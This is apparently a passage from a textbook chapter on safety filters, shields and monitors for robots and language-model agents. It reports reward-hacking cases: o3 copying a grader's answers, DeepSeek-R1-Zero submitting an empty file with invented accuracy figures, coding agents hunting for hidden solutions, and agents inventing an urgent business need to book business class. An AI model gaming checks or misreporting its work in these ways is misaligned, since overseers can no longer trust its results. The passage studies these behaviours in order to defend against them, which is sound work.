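A policy trained without a filter may perform badly when engineers add one later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed this with a small drone following a set path. A policy trained without a filter or a penalty for violations followed the path poorly when a filter corrected its actions. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

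In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two four-legged robots try to reach each other's touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy behind that filter, without penalizing the policy when the filter corrected its actions, and kept the filter on after training.

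In simulation, this robot won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Four robots trained with other safe learning methods and no filter won 37% to 56%. Adding the same filter to these four after training made them safer by 3 to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7 points.

In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter after training did more harm. Three of the four robots won less often with it. The best of them went from winning 68% of its games to 46%, and was no safer than before. The robot trained behind the filter won 77.5% of these games.

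Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to policies that learn to cooperate with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. They say the other robots kept proposing unsafe actions and played worse because of the frequent corrections. This is plausible, because a correction at the wrong moment can make a robot lose, so the policy has a reason to avoid it even without a penalty. But the paper reports only wins and violations, not how often the filter intervened. A policy also has no reason to avoid corrections that do not affect its chances of winning, so it could play well with the filter and still be unsafe without it.

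The researchers also tested the robots against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained behind the filter succeeded in seven trials in each role, while the next best robot succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance. The robot trained behind the filter avoided violations in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender, so the learned filter was not perfect even with the policy it was trained to protect.

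## Filtering the actions of language-model agents

A language model only produces text, but it can act when a program carries out the commands in that text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a program that gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a booking system. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the conversation record and prompts the model again. The task ends when the model replies without a tool call.

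The parts of a Markov decision process have rough counterparts in language-model agents. An action is a tool call with its arguments, such as a flight booking with a route and a travel class. The state is the conversation so far plus everything the tools can affect, such as files, databases and bank accounts. The model sees only the conversation, so part of the state is hidden from it. A failure state might be a deleted customer database or a payment to the wrong person. For coding agents, the reward in training usually comes from hidden tests that the agent's finished program has to pass.

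The policy is the language model. It writes each call in tokens (small pieces of text) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It usually doesn't calculate action values. Training makes replies that led to a high reward more likely, so the "best-rated" action here is one that training has made likely.

### Shortcuts that score well

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. If the hack is also forbidden or harmful, it is the language-model equivalent of an exploitative unsafe action.

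*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with an honest solution and possible shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a folder with the grader's answers and copied them in two calls. In another task, the agent had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, inferred that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

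Thaman used fixed rules to search the log of every run for such shortcuts. He then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed shortcuts. The table gives the share of runs with a shortcut for six of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
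| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder tasks offered the same shortcuts, but the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, although any single increase could be due to chance for models whose shortcut rates were near zero.

The two DeepSeek models provide the most direct evidence about reinforcement learning. They share a design and initial training, but DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement. The 95% confidence intervals for their rates on standard tasks do not overlap: 0.1–2.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. However, the models differ in everything that followed their initial training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

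These percentages come from one set of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns against pooling reward-hacking rates from different tests. The rates depend, for example, on whether an agent can inspect the scoring code.

Gui tested nine newer coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The tasks came from past changes to the projects, so correct solutions already existed. Gui removed these solutions from the test machines and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still searched for them in the project's stored history or elsewhere on the machine. The models typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when they got stuck.

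Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that contained the answers. This is plausible, but the study observed only the finished models.

### Exploitation, search or misunderstanding

An action is exploitative if the agent still takes it when the policy is frozen and exploration is switched off. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works on a task, so its policy is already frozen. It has no separate exploration rate, but the surrounding program usually samples tokens from the model's probabilities. This randomness remains after deployment, and so do any violations it causes. By this test, the shortcuts in both studies are exploitative.

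A frozen model can still explore within a task, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. In the log task, o3 explored when it found the answer folder, and exploited that discovery by copying the answers. Engineers can't switch off this kind of exploration, because an agent that never looks at its surroundings can't do the task. But a filter can let the agent look around and still block access to the grader's folder.

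The agents in Gui's study gained nothing by searching, because there was nothing to find. If training taught them to search anyway, they resemble the simulated mouse that kept going to the corner after researchers had moved the cheese. The searches could also be ordinary troubleshooting by a stuck agent. To allow for this, Gui counted routine browsing of a project's history as honest and flagged only attempts to reach later versions or the answer itself.

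Models may take some shortcuts because they misunderstand what is allowed. The instructions for the log task did not mention the answer folder. Models that displayed their reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut in 72% of the runs where they took one, often by saying it was more efficient. This suggests that they treated shortcuts as normal problem-solving, but Thaman cautions that displayed reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Misunderstanding is also a less convincing explanation for the invented accuracy figures.

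*EvilGenie* (2025), another test of reward hacking, compared clear and ambiguous programming problems. All three commercial coding agents in the test hacked the reward far more often on the ambiguous problems, but they also hacked it on clear ones, so ambiguity explains only some of the cases. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones.

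*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to book business trips under a company's travel rules. When an agent requested business class, the booking tool refused and replied that business class required an urgent business need. Agents without a filter often then made one up. They had just received the rule, so they weren't ignorant of it and were less likely to have misunderstood it. The experiment doesn't show whether training with rewards caused this behavior.

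Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may not remove a rewarded habit, whereas a filter can block the call in either case.

### Rules for individual calls

The simplest filters apply written rules to each proposed call. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

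Suppose someone tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The rules allow the robot to find the mug, fill it and pick it up. Before the robot pours, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of objects that may get wet. The laptop isn't on the list, so the filter stops the robot, though it would let the robot water a houseplant, which is listed.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules on ten categories of hazardous household tasks in simulation. The agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules may have prevented it from completing about 7% of the safe tasks it could otherwise do.

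In a second experiment, the researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Outside those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. But the researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them (17%) harmless.

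The checks took only milliseconds. The detection rates probably overstate how well the rules would catch new dangers, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. When they had a language model write the household rules from a few examples, those rules caught only 71% of the hazards in other cases, and about 4% of their alarms were false.

### Limits on access

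Engineers can also remove an agent's access to whatever makes a shortcut possible. Thaman repeated the tests with restricted file access, protected scoring files and stricter checks of each step. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers studied reward hacking during training by deliberately letting a model alter its own scoring environment. Their remedy changes the model's internal representations, but they acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

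Restricting access doesn't change the policy. The models in Gui's study had no access to the answers and still looked for them, much as the two-route drone may keep proposing the short route with a filter in place. If engineers later deploy the same model with fewer restrictions, its search may succeed.

### A shield computed from a manual

Anand and colleagues come closest to a formal shield. They start with a written manual, such as a company's travel rules, and have language models translate it into formal rules about the order of calls, their arguments and the duties an agent must complete. An algorithm turns the rules about order and duties into a finite game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. The algorithm marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable, the same reasoning used to identify doomed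 states.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. It allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. The agent first tries to book a train. The shield blocks the call and suggests checking the distance, which turns out to be 700 kilometres.

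The agent then proposes a business-class flight. A flight is now allowed, but the user gave no urgent reason, so the shield blocks this call too and suggests the same flight in economy. The agent makes that booking, which the shield requires before it lets the agent end the task.

The shield can block an unsafe call and return a message, as in post-shielding. Alternatively, it can set the probability of tokens that lead to unsafe calls to zero while the model is writing, which resembles pre-shielding. The second method helped Llama 3.1, a small model that often ignored the messages, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

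The researchers measured how often an agent completed a task in line with the manual in all five attempts. The table gives the results for two commercial models, with and without the version of the shield that sends messages.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
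| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Compliance rose in every row, but agents with the shield still failed at least one attempt on 23–74% of tasks. A failure can mean a breach of the manual or an unfinished task, so the figures don't give separate rates for missed violations and wrongly blocked calls. The shield added little delay for fast models. With Gemma 4 on company operations, the average time per proposed call rose from 0.64 to 0.75 seconds.

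### Predicting where the agent is heading

A rule about the next call may come too late if the danger builds up gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that is boiling water when its user asks it to fetch a parcel. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and stepping out are each safe, but the risk grows the longer the agent stays away.

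The monitor learns from recorded runs. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation follows another. In the example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives an estimated probability of about 17%. The monitor combines such estimates to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from now on.

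Suppose the stove is on and the agent plans to leave the kitchen. The monitor estimates a 0.86 chance of staying safe. Because this is below a threshold of 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the model's instructions, including the rule at risk and the evidence for the prediction. The agent can then turn off the stove before leaving. In a stricter version, the monitor ends the task instead.

Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases in simulated household tasks and completed 59.4% of tasks. With the threshold at 0.9, warnings reduced the unsafe share to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent reduced the unsafe share to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. With its probabilities calculated in advance, the monitor took less than 50 milliseconds per check.

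The researchers measured false alarms on driving software rather than a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms in safe runs, but in one collision scenario its warning came only 0.34 seconds before the crash. At 0.7, the warning came 23.9 seconds before the crash, but the monitor also raised alarms in every safe run.

Wang, Wei and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each model of behaviour. They calculate that a formal guarantee on the accuracy of the household predictions would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

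This monitor uses the agent's past behaviour to predict what it will probably do, whereas a probabilistic shield calculates the lowest risk the agent could still achieve. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm even when the agent still has a safe option. Its estimates may also become inaccurate when developers replace or retrain the model.

### Differences from a formal shield

Proving that a filter keeps an agent safe requires a safe set, but engineers usually have no model from which to compute one for a language-model agent. They can't list everything that might happen after the agent runs a command on the internet or emails a customer. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that runtime monitors for such agents guarantee safety only for one step or a few.

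One reply is that a filter doesn't need a model of the whole world. The shield for travel bookings models only the procedure in the manual, which is small enough to analyse completely. But its guarantee covers only the formal version of the manual. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may be wrong, especially for ambiguous rules. Even a perfect translation would omit any harm that the manual doesn't mention.

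This shield also relies on a language model to interpret requests and tool results, and errors in interpretation can make the agent fail its tasks. In the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, an agent running the model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the interpreter. With any of five open models not specially trained for the job, the figure was 7% or less, which is worse than without a shield. With a small model that the researchers trained for the job, it was 68%.

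A second difference is that the same call can be harmless or harmful depending on context. A transfer of $100 to Bob may be routine if Bob is the user's son and a mistake if he is a new colleague. Installing a program may be allowed only after a security scan. Anand and colleagues tested Progent, a system that limits an agent's permissions, on tasks of this kind. Progent's rules allowed or blocked each call based only on its arguments. A language model could rewrite the rules during a task, but a blocked call became permitted only once in all the runs. Filters that keep a history of earlier calls and results can handle such cases.

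A record of past actions also helps a filter when harmless steps add up to harm. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email the records to a stranger. A filter that tracks what the agent has read can block the email, just as the water-tank shield tracked how long ago the valve had opened. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole plans. Before any tool runs, its system checks which permissions each planned step needs and whether the step is irreversible. It also tracks the permissions an agent has accumulated over the conversation.

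It is hard to decide what the filter should store. If it stores only the fact that the agent has read customer records, it may have to block every later email, including harmless ones. If it instead checks whether each email contains the records, it has to interpret free text and can make mistakes. A model that is still being trained with the filter in place may learn to exploit those mistakes.

Blocking harmful calls doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that filters stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because blocked agents sometimes found another unsafe route. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a controlled study of such checks, agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes them slower and more expensive to run.

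Blocked agents can also get stuck. In one test by Anand and colleagues, a filter that used a language model as a judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple look-ups, because it misread a rule about user confirmation. Their own shield reduces this problem by suggesting a permitted call. It can't force the agent to take the suggestion, so in the experiments shown in the table it let agents stop after 25 calls even if they had not finished.

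A filter can sometimes improve an agent's performance as well as its safety. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks on call arguments and database contents raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because an unnoticed violation could otherwise corrupt the database and make the task impossible to finish.

All these filters act on tool calls, but an agent can also do harm through what it tells people. A travel agent that can't book a forbidden flight could still tell a customer that the booking succeeded. Anand and colleagues therefore consider their shield unsuitable for agents that have to converse with people.
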